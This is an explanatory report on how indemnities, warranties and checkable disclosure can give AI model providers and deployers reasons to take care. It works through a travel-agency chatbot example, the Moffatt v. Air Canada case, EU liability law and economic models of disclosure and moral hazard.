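# Indemnities and Verifiable Disclosure as Safety Incentives in Foundation Model Supply Chains

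## The supply chain and the two ways to assign its risks

A foundation model is a large AI model that one company trains on a broad body of data and many other companies adapt to their own purposes. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Most companies that sell products built on these models pay a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access and add their own instructions, data and software. When a product harms someone, the fault may lie in the model, in what the company built around it, or in how the two work together. The company that sold the product has to answer the complaint, but it can see little of how the developer made or tested the model.

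In a foundation model supply chain, the *provider* trains the model and supplies it to others, and the *deployer* builds a product or service on it. Two instruments could give the provider a reason to manage the risks it passes on. An *indemnity* is a contractual promise to pay when harm occurs. *Verifiable disclosure* is documentation of the model, made before any harm occurs, in a form that others can check. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses "provider" more broadly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a firm that builds a product on someone else's model is also a provider under that law, of an AI "system".

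### From the model to the traveler

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of competing travel agencies, each of which could cut costs by using a chatbot to deal with customers. A traveler asks about the terms for cancelling a booking, and the chatbot responds with unqualified legal advice. Suppose the advice is wrong and the traveler loses money by acting on it.

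Several firms contributed to that answer. A provider trained the language model. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, runs the model on its servers. An application builder wrote the software that connects the model to the agency's website, booking records and terms of sale. The traveler sees only the agency's name. In the simplest case, the agency builds the chatbot itself and is also the deployer. If it buys the chatbot from a specialist firm that sells to many agencies, the chain has an additional link and contract, and the specialist is a customer in one contract and a supplier in the other.

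The chain also extends back to the firms that design chips and those that collect and label data. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) has separate advice for firms that adapt a model before others build on it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 model providers, searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and found relationships among about 9,700 organizations. That count is incomplete because private deals leave no public trace and the search was densest around the large providers. The network looks more like a web than a line. OpenAI, for instance, is a research lab, a supplier of models to other firms and the operator of its own chatbot.

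### What the agency inherits and cannot inspect

The agency takes on decisions the provider made earlier along with the model itself. Four of them matter most for the chatbot.

- **Training data.** The model may have learned its idea of cancellation rights from outdated statutes or from the law of another country. The agency has no list of the texts and cannot read them off the finished model.
- **Refusal training.** Providers train models further so that they decline certain requests, including requests for advice that calls for a qualified professional. The agency does not know which kinds of legal question this training covered, or how thoroughly.
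- **Test results.** The provider tests the model before release and chooses which results to share. A test on legal questions may exist that the agency never sees.
- **Updates.** The provider can change the model behind an unchanged interface. A chatbot that passed the agency's checks in March may answer differently in April.

The agency can test the model itself by asking it a few hundred cancellation questions, but it then knows only how the model handled those questions on that day. Updates are the harder problem, because the agency may be unable to repair the damage they cause. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Supply Chains* that a firm sometimes cannot reverse an upstream change by changing its own product, and that its only remedy may then be to switch suppliers.

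Hopkins and colleagues also note that a firm usually knows its direct supplier and sometimes the tier above, but rarely the whole chain. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model (trains it further on examples the firm chooses), and those examples overlap with data the provider had already used. The product may then be overconfident on the overlapping material, and the firm has no reason to watch for it.

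*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons a user firm may not learn of a risk. A supplier may know of the risk but not disclose it, most likely for commercial confidentiality. The supplier may not know that it created the risk. Or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' technologies are combined, and so stay hidden until the product is in use. A duty to disclose helps in the first case but does much less in the other two, unless it also requires someone to look for risks.

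Under the EU's AI Act, firms that build on a general-purpose model should receive enough information from its provider to have a "good understanding" of it, according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). The Act also encourages the EU's AI Office to recommend voluntary terms for contracts between suppliers and the firms that build on their work, but as of November 2026 the office had published none.

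### Who can reduce which risk

Some flaws are easiest to fix in the model itself. If the model gives legal opinions too readily, the provider can train it further, and every agency, bank and clinic that uses it benefits. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that when models reproduce sensitive training data or generate prohibited content, a limit inside the model is more reliable than a separate safeguard by each firm downstream. In Tsoy's travel example, the provider's safety training likewise helps all the agencies, whereas an agency that trains the model on its private data helps only itself, though its data are closer to what its own customers ask.

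The agency controls how the chatbot is used. It writes the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every question, and can tell the model to quote the booking terms word for word and pass legal questions to staff. It decides whether the chatbot can only read a booking or can also cancel it and issue a refund. It also decides whether a person reviews answers before they go out, and whether the chatbot talks to the public or only helps employees draft replies. A provider with thousands of customers cannot foresee all these arrangements, so the agency has to manage some of the risk.

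Providers make some of that work a condition of use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets special requirements for high-risk uses of its Claude models. For legal work, it requires human oversight and disclosure that an AI is involved when the model's output reaches consumers. The agency has to pay for the staff who provide that oversight. Cloud hosts divide responsibility in a similar way. Microsoft separates an AI product into layers, from the platform that runs the model to the application and its use, and generally makes whoever performs a task responsible for its security.

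In practice, the boundary is less clear. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* warns that firms that modify a model can compromise its safety features, so an agency that fine-tunes carelessly may undo what the provider did well. After fine-tuning, the provider's contribution is hard to separate from the agency's, and Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup. This makes it hard to apply any rule under which the firm at fault pays. Testers are also most likely to miss failures that come from the combination, because current evaluations cover the model or the finished application but not the components in between, according to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026).

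Information has to travel up the chain as well as down. The agency learns of the bad answers first, and the provider can correct them for everyone only if it hears about them. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) therefore recommends that downstream firms report serious incidents, including near misses, to the provider.

Industry bodies have tried to write down such divisions of labor, recently in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). But a list of tasks doesn't determine who pays when someone neglects one.

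### The basic terms

The table gives the main terms in plain words, each with an invented example from the travel agency.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | A promise to defend another party against third-party claims and pay what they cost | A traveler sues the agency over the chatbot's advice; the provider hires the lawyers and pays the settlement |
| Warranty | A promise that a product has a stated quality or will not fail, with a remedy if the promise is broken | The provider promises that the model will decline 99 of 100 legal questions, and refunds a month's fees if it does not |
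| Liability cap | A contract term that limits what one party can recover from the other, often to a year's fees | The agency pays $24,000 a year and loses $100,000; it recovers at most $24,000 |
| Verifiable disclosure | Information about a product that the recipient or a third party can check for truth | The provider publishes a test score together with the questions, so that the agency can rerun the test |
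| Attestation | A signed statement, by a person or a machine, that a stated fact about a product or process is true | An auditor signs a statement that the model now on sale is the version it tested |
| Adverse selection | Bad products crowd out good ones because buyers cannot tell them apart | Agencies cannot recognize the careful provider and will not pay extra for it, so it stops spending on tests |
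| Moral hazard | Taking less care because someone else bears the cost of failure | An agency with a full indemnity stops reviewing the chatbot's answers |

An indemnity covers what outsiders claim from the agency, but not the bookings the agency loses when the incident becomes known. To recover those losses, the agency needs a warranty or an ordinary claim for breach of contract. A liability cap elsewhere in the contract may also limit the indemnity, unless the contract exempts it. An attestation is narrower than a disclosure. It concerns one stated fact, and its worth depends on who signed it and what the signer stands to lose if it is false.

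Adverse selection is a problem of hidden quality that arises before the sale. The economist George Akerlof gave the classic account in 1970, using the market for used cars. Moral hazard is a problem of hidden effort that arises once someone else bears the losses. In a chain of firms, it can occur at either end. A provider has little reason to test if its customers absorb every loss, and an agency with a full guarantee has little reason to supervise.

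### What a contract settles and what an outsider can claim

The traveler never signed anything with the provider, so a contract between the provider and the agency determines which of them ultimately bears a loss but cannot remove any claim the law gives the traveler. The traveler may also have a separate contract with the agency. A single wrong answer can therefore lead to a dispute between traveler and agency and, later, another between agency and provider, each under different rules.

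*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how the first dispute can end. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that a passenger who had already traveled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy page ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He also rejected a defense based on its contract terms, because Air Canada had not produced them. The airline had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot's nature, so the decision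 does not establish who supplied it or whether it used a language model. Moffatt did not need to know either to win his claim, and whether the airline could recover the money from a supplier was a separate matter between the two firms.

Elsewhere an injured person may be able to claim directly from the supplier. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component made that product defective and the product's maker integrated it or agreed to its integration. The injured person can claim the whole sum from either firm, and no contract can limit that right. The firm that pays may then pursue the other under national law, where the contract between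 them matters again. A component maker is not liable if the defect is due to the design of the finished product, which roughly follows the division of control between provider and deployer. The directive covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, so a traveler who lost only a refund would have to rely on other law, as Moffatt did.

Contracts therefore have most influence on what the two firms do, but it is unclear what they should contain. A provider that has to pay for its customers' losses might test its model more thoroughly, or it might raise its prices and carry on as before. Requiring checkable evidence might work better, but testing costs money, the evidence may expose trade secrets, and providers with good results might publish them anyway, a prediction that economists call unraveling. The contract may also affect how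 careful the deployer is, which matters because both firms can reduce the risk (a situation known as two-sided moral hazard). An agency may dismiss the employee who used to read the chatbot's answers because it holds a guarantee, or because it takes a test report's good score on someone else's questions as proof that the chatbot is safe with its own.

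## Why sellers with proof reveal it, and why many stay silent

A provider with an excellent test result has an obvious reason to publish it. Economists have a well-known argument that, under certain conditions, a provider with a mediocre result will publish too. If so, an agency choosing a model needs no law that forces providers to disclose, only one that stops them from lying. But the conditions often fail, and what the agency should infer from a provider's silence depends on which one has failed.

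### The box of apples

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who has no competitors and sells to each customer only once. He chose this case because it gives the seller the most reason to mislead. The seller offers closed boxes of apples, and buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100. The seller knows the number and may state it exactly, state a minimum or leave the box unlabeled, but he cannot lie.

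Suppose a box of apples is labeled "at least six". If it held seven, the seller could truthfully have written "at least seven" and charged more, so a buyer can infer that it holds exactly six. If a box has no label, the buyer can rule out three apples, because that seller would have written "at least three". Only a seller with an empty box gains nothing from a label, so the buyer treats an unlabeled box as empty. Buyers therefore pay only for the smallest number of apples the label allows, and the seller does best to state the exact number.

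Disclosure is not surprising when there are many sellers, since those with full boxes want to stand out. The reasoning still holds for a monopolist, who has no rivals. Suppose he would put the same label on a box of 80 apples as on a box of 20, and buyers think the two equally likely. They will pay for about 50 apples. When he has 80, he would do better to write "80". Buyers can work this out, so they read the shared label as 20. They can do this without any experience of the seller, by asking who would gain from saying so little.

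Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, traced step by step the unraveling that economists predict. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay a dollar for each point they expect. If nobody discloses, every product sells for $50, so all sellers above 50 disclose. The rest now average 25, so those above 25 disclose, then those above 12.5, until only the worst seller is silent. Grossman pointed to Paul Milgrom for a game-theoretic version of the argument, which Milgrom published in 1981 in *Good News and Bad News*.

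The argument has four conditions. First, the seller must know the quality of what he sells. Second, he must be unable to lie, which in practice means that he guarantees his claims and buyers ignore any claim he will not guarantee. Third, disclosing and checking quality must cost nothing. Buyers can easily check a count of apples, but no outsider can settle a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. For qualities of that kind, Grossman looked to warranties instead. Fourth, buyers must infer from a seller's silence that his quality is low.

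### When proof costs money

Keep the sellers whose quality runs from 0 to 100, but let proof cost $10, perhaps as an auditor's fee. A seller of quality *q* now keeps *q* − 10 if he proves it. If he stays silent he gets the average quality of all silent sellers. When everyone below some threshold *t* is silent, that average is *t*/2, and the seller exactly at the threshold is indifferent:

*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20.

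The bottom fifth of sellers stay silent and sell at $10. If proof costs $25, the bottom half stay silent, and at $50 or more nobody discloses. Buyers can then infer from silence only that quality is below some level, which may be fairly high, so they cannot assume the worst.

Robert Verrecchia studied this problem in 1983 for a manager deciding whether to release information about an asset's value. As Richardson (2001) recounts in *Discretionary Disclosure*, Verrecchia showed that the threshold for disclosure rises with the cost of disclosing. In 1990 he added that the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts the firm more. An AI provider's main cost may be what competitors learn from a detailed test report, which could far exceed the cost of writing it.

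Disclosure of this kind can also be wasteful. In the $10 example, every product would have sold without it. The average seller earns $50 if nobody discloses, but $42 when four-fifths of sellers pay for proof. Each seller's proof raises his own price at the expense of the silent ones. *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) concluded that a free market produces more disclosure than is socially optimal and that the government should subsidize sales without it. The paper warned that this result seems to depend on special features of its model, in particular the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent. The example also takes quality as given, so the $42 leaves out any gain from providers improving their results because they expect to show them.

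### When buyers cannot tell ignorance from concealment

Ronald Dye's 1985 model is the standard account of a seller who may have nothing to disclose, though Golding had already worked out a numerical version. Suppose a quarter of sellers don't know their quality because their tests were inconclusive. Buyers cannot tell them from sellers who are hiding a bad result.

Take 100 sellers. Twenty-five know nothing, and their products average 50. Of the 75 who know, the 25 with quality below 33 stay silent, and their products average about 17. The 50 silent sellers together average 33, so buyers pay $33 for a silent seller's product, and a seller who knows that his quality is 30 gains by keeping quiet. In general, if *p* is the share of ignorant sellers and quality runs from 0 to 1, an informed seller discloses only above

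*T* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*).

The threshold below which informed sellers stay silent is high even when few sellers are ignorant. If one seller in 100 is ignorant, the bottom 9 percent of informed sellers can still withhold their proof. Buyers who dislike risk pay less for an unlabeled product, which lowers the threshold somewhat.

The ignorant sellers bear the cost, since they receive $33 for products worth $50 on average. They would like to prove their ignorance, but an outside auditor can hardly certify what a company does not know. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) makes this point and describes informed firms as riding "on the coattails" of ignorant ones. A firm might instead earn a reputation for publishing bad results as well as good ones. Golding doubted that such a reputation would last, because after a run of good products the firm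 could pass off a bad one as untested with little risk of discovery.

Concealment also weakens a firm's incentive to improve its product. An improvement raises the firm's price only if the test works and the result is good enough to publish. If a quarter of tests are inconclusive, two-thirds of the conclusive results are good enough to publish, so the firm captures on average half the value of an improvement (3/4 × 2/3). Golding concluded that average quality ends up too low.

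### When sellers would rather not know

A seller's ignorance can be a choice as well as bad luck. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a seller may decline to test, even when testing is free, to avoid later demands for the results.

Whether sellers test too little or too much depends partly on the disclosure rule. Suppose a plot of land is worth either nothing or $100, with equal odds, and a $20 survey would reveal which without changing how anyone uses the land. If the owner must disclose the survey, he can expect $50 with or without it, so he saves the $20. If he may keep quiet, and buyers pay a silent owner $50, he gets $100 half the time and $50 the other half. That averages $75, so he buys the survey even though it has no social value. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives socially excessive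 incentives to acquire information, and he favored mandatory disclosure for sellers. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020) showed that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome when owners already know more than buyers before they investigate, and that voluntary disclosure is then sometimes more efficient.

Polinsky and Shavell reached a more mixed result for dangerous products, where information is useful because it helps people decide whether to buy. A firm that must publish what it finds usually captures only part of that value (exactly half, if demand is linear), so it tests too little. Letting firms hide bad results makes testing more profitable. In their example, nine buyers in ten value the product at 5 and one in ten at 7, and the product causes expected harm of either 4 or 6, which buyers bear. Testing costs 0.2 for half of firms and 1 for the other half. The table gives the outcome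 when high harm is common and when it is rare.

| Chance that harm is high | Disclosure rule | What a test is worth to the firm | Who tests | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Mandatory | 0.175 | Nobody | 0.15 |
| 75% | Voluntary | 0.218 | Firms with cheap tests | 0.163 |
| 20% | Mandatory | 0.22 | Firms with cheap tests | 0.79 |
| 20% | Voluntary | 0.53 | Firms with cheap tests | 0.70 |

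When high harm is common, a duty to disclose makes a test worth slightly less than it costs, so no firm tests and nobody learns anything. Without the duty, some firms test, and the few with good news publish it. When high harm is rare, the same firms test under either rule, so the duty's only effect is to reveal bad news they would have hidden. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which rule is better. They note that this difficulty would disappear if a regulator could perfectly control how much firms test, but actual testing rules are narrow. For example, US law requires bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for heavier riders.

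Whether sellers test also depends on whether buyers expect them to. In the earlier example of sellers between 0 and 100, a fully reliable test might cost $20. If nobody tests, a silent seller gets $50. A lone tester has a 50% chance of good news, which adds $25 on average, so the test is worth only $12.50 and no seller buys it. If everybody tests, buyers assume a silent seller has the worst product and pay nothing for it, while a tested product earns $50 on average, so sellers keep testing. Golding found that both outcomes are stable for any test costing between $12.50 and $50. An industry in which no firm publishes results can therefore stay that way, although each firm would publish if the others did.

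Golding argues that if mandatory testing only sorts good products from bad, it costs money and adds nothing for buyers who do not mind risk. But a mandate can also lead firms to improve their products. In one of his examples, rescaled to dollars, an improvement that costs under $2 adds $25 to average quality, yet no firm makes it until the law requires testing. In this example, the mandate raises welfare if a test costs about $20 and lowers it if a test costs $25.

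Liability also changes these incentives, and the direction depends on what the seller is liable for. Golding remarked that a liability rule for withheld information could discourge firms from testing at all. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that sellers disclose their information less often as the damages for withholding it rise, or as detection becomes more likely. A buyer who can claim damages has less to fear from silence and will pay a silent seller more. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found that the risk of a lawsuit for hiding bad news leads firms to disclose less good news. Investors who expect the law to force out bad news are reassured by silence, so a firm has less need to pay for proof that things are going well. Marinovic and Varas still thought that stricter law may be an efficient way to get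 information to markets, especially where disclosure gives away business secrets.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm whether or not it was careful. Polinsky and Shavell show that buyers who expect full compensation no longer care how risky the product is, so a duty to disclose makes no difference to them. The firm still has a reason to test, because it needs to estimate its liability costs before setting a price. If buyers can reduce the danger by using the product differently, the firm also gains by publishing even unfavorable results, because it pays for accidents that the information could have prevented. Under a negligence rule, careful firms do not pay, so their incentives are the same as with no liability.

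### A test in the laboratory

Real markets mix all these causes of silence, so it is hard to tell whether buyers draw the inference that unraveling depends on. An experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) removed the other causes. The 2018 version of the paper describes 324 subjects, mostly undergraduates, who each played 45 rounds in a laboratory at Harvard Business School.

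In each round the computer paired a sender with a receiver, changing partners between rounds, and showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number or stay silent, at no cost, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. A receiver earned more the closer the guess was to the number, while a sender earned more the higher the guess, whatever the number was. Everyone knew these rules, so the theory predicts that senders report every number from 2 to 5 and receivers take silence to mean 1.

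Some subjects kept one role throughout, and others changed roles at random. After each round, one group learned the true number, the guess and their own payoff, and the others received no feedback.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
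| Senders who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess when the sender was silent | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Disclosure was high overall but lower than predicted in the middle of the range, where more than half of the senders holding a 2 stayed silent unless they received feedback. Without feedback, senders earned more by hiding a 2 than by showing it, because receivers guessed about 2.25 on average after a silence. When Jin and colleagues asked senders what they thought receivers would guess, their answers were close to the truth. Receivers overrated silent senders by about half a point and, when asked, greatly underestimated how often senders reported a 2. The same person could judge receivers well as a sender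 and still be too trusting as a receiver. Most individual receivers were close to being either properly skeptical or treating silence as no information at all.

Feedback after every round made receivers' guesses much more accurate. In the last 15 rounds with feedback, they guessed 1.50 on average when the truth was 1.46. Without feedback and with fixed roles, their guesses were still about 0.6 too high. Receivers were barely more accurate in an extra task that paid ten times as much, and their guesses did not improve after they saw a table of how often senders had reported each number. The pattern was the same in a version with ten numbers instead of five.

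Other experiments found partly similar results. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) had buyers bid against one another in auctions and found that unraveling did occur, which suggests that competition among buyers may encourage disclosure. Li and Schipper (2018) found that subjects had trouble applying what they learned with one range of qualities to another. Outside the laboratory, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that films that studios withheld from critics until release tended to be worse, and that audiences did not fully account for this. Restaurants often do not post their hygiene grades when posting is optional.

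The experiment is a stylized game with students, whereas a company that buys a model has contracts, staff and perhaps a lawyer. But receivers in the game have two advantages that a company buying a model usually lacks. They know for certain that the sender has the information, and the sender has only one thing to disclose.

### When a provider's silence costs it customers

Suppose that a provider publishes nothing about how often its model gives wrong legal advice. What the travel agency should infer depends on whether the provider has the result. If the provider publishes scores on most of the usual tests but omits one that all its competitors report, it probably has the result. If the missing result concerns cancellation rights in one small country, the provider has probably never tested for it, and its silence is weak evidence of anything. The agency can reduce its uncertainty by asking.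 The provider must then answer, refuse, or admit that it has not run the test, and each of these responses is more informative than a gap in a public report.

The agency must also be able to check the answer, which must concern the current version of the model. Providers that choose their own tests can also reveal little by choosing uninformative ones. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that when sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could do better by raising the standard for a pass. An agency that sees only "passed" doesn't learn by how much the model exceeded the standard.

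The agency must also be able to act on its suspicion. Grossman's buyer can simply refuse to buy the box, but an agency can refuse a model only if another would serve it nearly as well and moving its chatbot to that model is cheap. The agency also needs to find out when it was wrong, as the receivers with feedback did. A traveler who acts on bad advice may complain months later or never, and even after a complaint the agency rarely learns what the provider knew when it sold the model.

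Finally, the agency must stand to lose something when the model gives wrong advice. If travelers bear the loss and cannot trace it to the model, the agency has little reason to pay more for a safer one. An indemnity from the provider has a similar effect, because an agency that expects the provider to pay every claim has less reason to care what the provider did not disclose. The indemnity also gives the provider a reason to warn the agency about weaknesses the agency could guard against, but it makes the agency less likely to act on the warning.

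## What a guarantee does to the care of seller and buyer

An agency that cannot check a model's quality before buying it can often tell afterward that the model has failed. If the chatbot misstates a cancellation term, the agency can show the error by comparing the transcript with the booking terms. A provider can therefore promise to pay for failures without proving anything about quality. Economists have studied such promises mainly through product warranties, and their analysis also applies to indemnities because both shift the cost of a failure from buyer to seller.

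### Why buyers distrust a partial warranty

In the second half of his 1981 paper, Grossman turned from boxes of apples to products that can break down. Buyers cannot easily verify how well a maker built a car, but anyone can see that it has broken down. The seller knows how likely a breakdown is and may promise to pay the buyer if one happens. He again has no competitors and sells to each customer once, and his buyers dislike risk.

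Suppose a machine is worth $1,000 to a buyer if it works and nothing if it breaks. The seller can charge $1,000 and promise a full refund if it breaks. The buyer comes out even either way, so he need not care how often the machine fails. A seller whose machines fail 10% of the time keeps an average of $900 per machine, while one whose machines fail half the time keeps $500.

Now suppose a seller asks for $900 and offers to refund only $400. A good seller would keep $860 on average, less than he could earn with a full warranty, so he would not make this offer. A bad seller would keep $700, which is $200 more than he would earn with a full warranty. The offer is more profitable than a full warranty only for a seller whose machines fail more than one time in six. At any such failure rate the buyer loses money on average, because he gains $100 from a working machine and loses $500 on a broken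 one. The buyer can work this out from the offer alone, so he refuses it.

Changing the price does not help the seller. A buyer who dislikes risk values a full warranty more than it costs the seller, so any other contract can make the seller better off only by making the buyer worse off. Good and bad sellers therefore offer the same full warranty at the same price. Unlike a label on a box of apples, this warranty does not reveal quality, but it protects the buyer and makes the bad seller pay for his own breakdowns. Grossman took quality as given. If the seller can improve the product, a full warranty also makes him spend the right amount on it, because he weighs the cost of better work against the whole loss it prevents, as Wehrt (1998) explains in *Warranties*, a survey of this literature.

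The two halves of Grossman's paper together imply that sellers should disclose quality when buyers can verify it and offer a guarantee when buyers can verify failures. A provider can disclose its model's test score, but it cannot prove that the model will answer next year's travelers correctly. It can promise to pay for wrong answers that come to light. Neither disclosure nor a guarantee helps when nobody notices the failure, as when a chatbot talks a traveler out of a refund he was due.

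### Warranties as signals

In Michael Spence's earlier model (1977), many sellers compete, and those with better products offer larger warranties because they expect to pay out less often. Buyers who have learned from experience that larger warranties go with better products can infer quality from the warranty. Grossman's buyers need no such experience, so his argument better suits a new product with a single seller.

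Suppose a careless maker builds a product for $100 and 30% of its units fail, while a careful maker spends $150 and 10% fail. Buyers cannot tell the two apart, so without a warranty the careless maker wins on price. If a failure costs the buyer $1,000 and both makers promise to cover it, the careless maker must charge $400 to break even and the careful one only $250. The careful maker can charge less whenever the warranty pays more than $250 per failure. The careless maker could copy an advertisement for nothing, but copying the warranty costs it three times as much as it costs its rival. Wehrt notes that a warranty is a credible signal of quality only because courts enforce it, and that the signal fails if the firm dissolves before the defects appear.

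The evidence that warranties signal quality is mixed. *Monopoly Provision of Product Warranties* (Tan, 1988) cites four studies from the 1980s that found only a weak link between warranty coverage and product quality, and not always a positive one. Grossman was surprised that sellers did not offer warranties more often. He doubted that careless buyers were the whole explanation, since insurers cover many of the same risks. For example, a homeowner can buy theft insurance from an insurer but not from the company that sold the burglar alarm.

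One explanation is that buyers misjudge the risk. Spence showed that if buyers underestimate how often a product fails, competing sellers will offer partial warranties, or none if the buyers do not mind risk. Scheffman and Appelbaum (1980), in *Product Reliability, Warranties and Producer Liability, and Advertising*, thought Spence had treated buyers' beliefs too simply, because sellers can influence them. In their short-run model, competing sellers may profit from misleading buyers about reliability but never from informing them. Buyers who overrate a product will pay more for it and ask for less cover, so a seller who corrects them has to lower the price or improve the warranty. Scheffman and Appelbaum acknowledge that reputation, which the model leaves out, would temper the result.

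### When the buyer's care matters too

Grossman also assumed that the buyer cannot affect the chance of a breakdown, which is false for many products. Whether a car engine breaks down depends on how well it was built and how responsibly it is driven, and a chatbot likewise depends on both its provider and its deployer. Cooper and Ross (1985) studied this two-sided moral hazard in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*.

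Let the seller spend *x* on care and the buyer *y*, and let *P*(*x*, *y*) be the chance of a failure that costs *L*. The two together do best when they minimize

*x* + *y* + *P* × *L*.

The seller and buyer should each spend on care until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by a dollar. But under a warranty that pays *w* after a failure, the seller minimizes *x* + *P* × *w* and the buyer minimizes *y* + *P* × (*L* − *w*), where *x* and *y* are what the seller and buyer spend on care, *P* is the probability of failure, and *L* is the loss. The seller spends the right amount only if *w* equals *L*, and the buyer only if *w* is zero. Cooper and Ross concluded that the best available warranty normally covers part of the loss, which gives both sides some reason to take care, but not enough.

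Wehrt reports that John Kambhu showed in 1982 that no rule for sharing a loss gives both seller and buyer the right incentive to take care if nobody can observe their care and the buyer receives exactly what the seller pays. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the corresponding point about AI, that a rule which leaves one party without exposure encourages that party to invest too little.

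Two-sided moral hazard also helps explain why warranties are a poor guide to quality. In Tan's model, a larger warranty makes the seller build better and the buyer take less care, so where the buyer's care matters more, products with larger warranties break down more often. Real warranties show signs of the same problem. According to Wehrt, they often exclude aggressive use and poor maintenance, and often give longer cover to parts deep inside a product, where the buyer cannot interfere. AI contracts have similar terms. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) notes that OpenAI's contracts withhold an indemnity from customers who disabled or ignored its safety features.

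### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a failure of a deployer's product costs $1,000,000 and has a 10% chance of happening each year. The provider can spend $30,000 on care, which cuts the chance by 5 percentage points and saves $50,000 a year on average. The deployer can spend $20,000, which cuts it by 3 percentage points and saves $30,000. Both kinds of care are worth their cost, but neither firm can see whether the other has taken care. The totals include both firms' costs because the provider may recover some of its own by charging a higher price.

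| Contract | Who takes care | Chance of failure | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | Deployer | 7% | $70,000 | $20,000 | $90,000 |
| Full indemnity | Provider | 5% | $50,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Loss split 50/50 | Neither | 10% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Indemnity capped at $100,000 | Deployer | 7% | $70,000 | $20,000 | $90,000 |
| Deployer keeps the loss and pays for proven care | Both | 2% | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 plus checking |

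A full indemnity gives the provider a reason it would otherwise lack to spend money on care, but it leaves the deployer with no such reason. Full indemnity gives the lower total cost only because the provider's care happens to prevent more harm for its cost than the deployer's does.

An even split of the loss is the worst contract in the table. Taking care would save the provider only $25,000 but cost it $30,000, and would save the deployer $15,000 but cost it $20,000, so neither firm does it. The provider takes care only if it bears at least 60% of the loss, and the deployer only if the provider bears at most a third. No split meets both conditions, and if the provider's share is between a third and 60%, neither firm takes care.

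With a low cap on the indemnity, both parties act as they would without one. If the provider owes at most $100,000 of a $1 million loss, taking care saves it $5,000 a year but costs $30,000. The deployer bears the other $900,000, so it takes as much care as it would with no indemnity. The cap would have to reach $600,000 before the provider changed its behavior, and for most customers a cap set at a year's fees would be far lower.

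Kambhu's result does not apply to the last contract, because the deployer pays for care that someone has observed. The deployer bears the whole loss, so it still has a reason to be careful. It pays the provider $30,000 on proof that the provider has done the safety work, and it gains $50,000 from that work. The total is $70,000 plus the price of checking, so checking beats full indemnity only if it costs less than $10,000 per deployer. Many deployers can share one check. A $200,000 audit would cost ten deployers $20,000 each, which is too much, but it would cost 100 deployers only $2,000 each. The proven work must also reduce failures, or the deployer pays $30,000 for nothing.

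*Quality implications of warranties in a supply chain* (2005) supports the use of inspection in physical supply chains. It examined a manufacturer that combines a supplier's components with its own, where neither can observe the other's quality. A penalty on the supplier for defects found when the components arrive leads both to the ideal quality, even if the inspection misses some, because a higher penalty can make up for the missed defects. If an inspection finds one defect in four, a penalty four times as large gives the supplier the same incentive. When inspections are too sparse, however, the required penalty may exceed what a failure costs the manufacturer, which the paper treats as unfair. A deployer that tests each new model version on arrival could use a similar contract, provided that its tests find enough of the faults.

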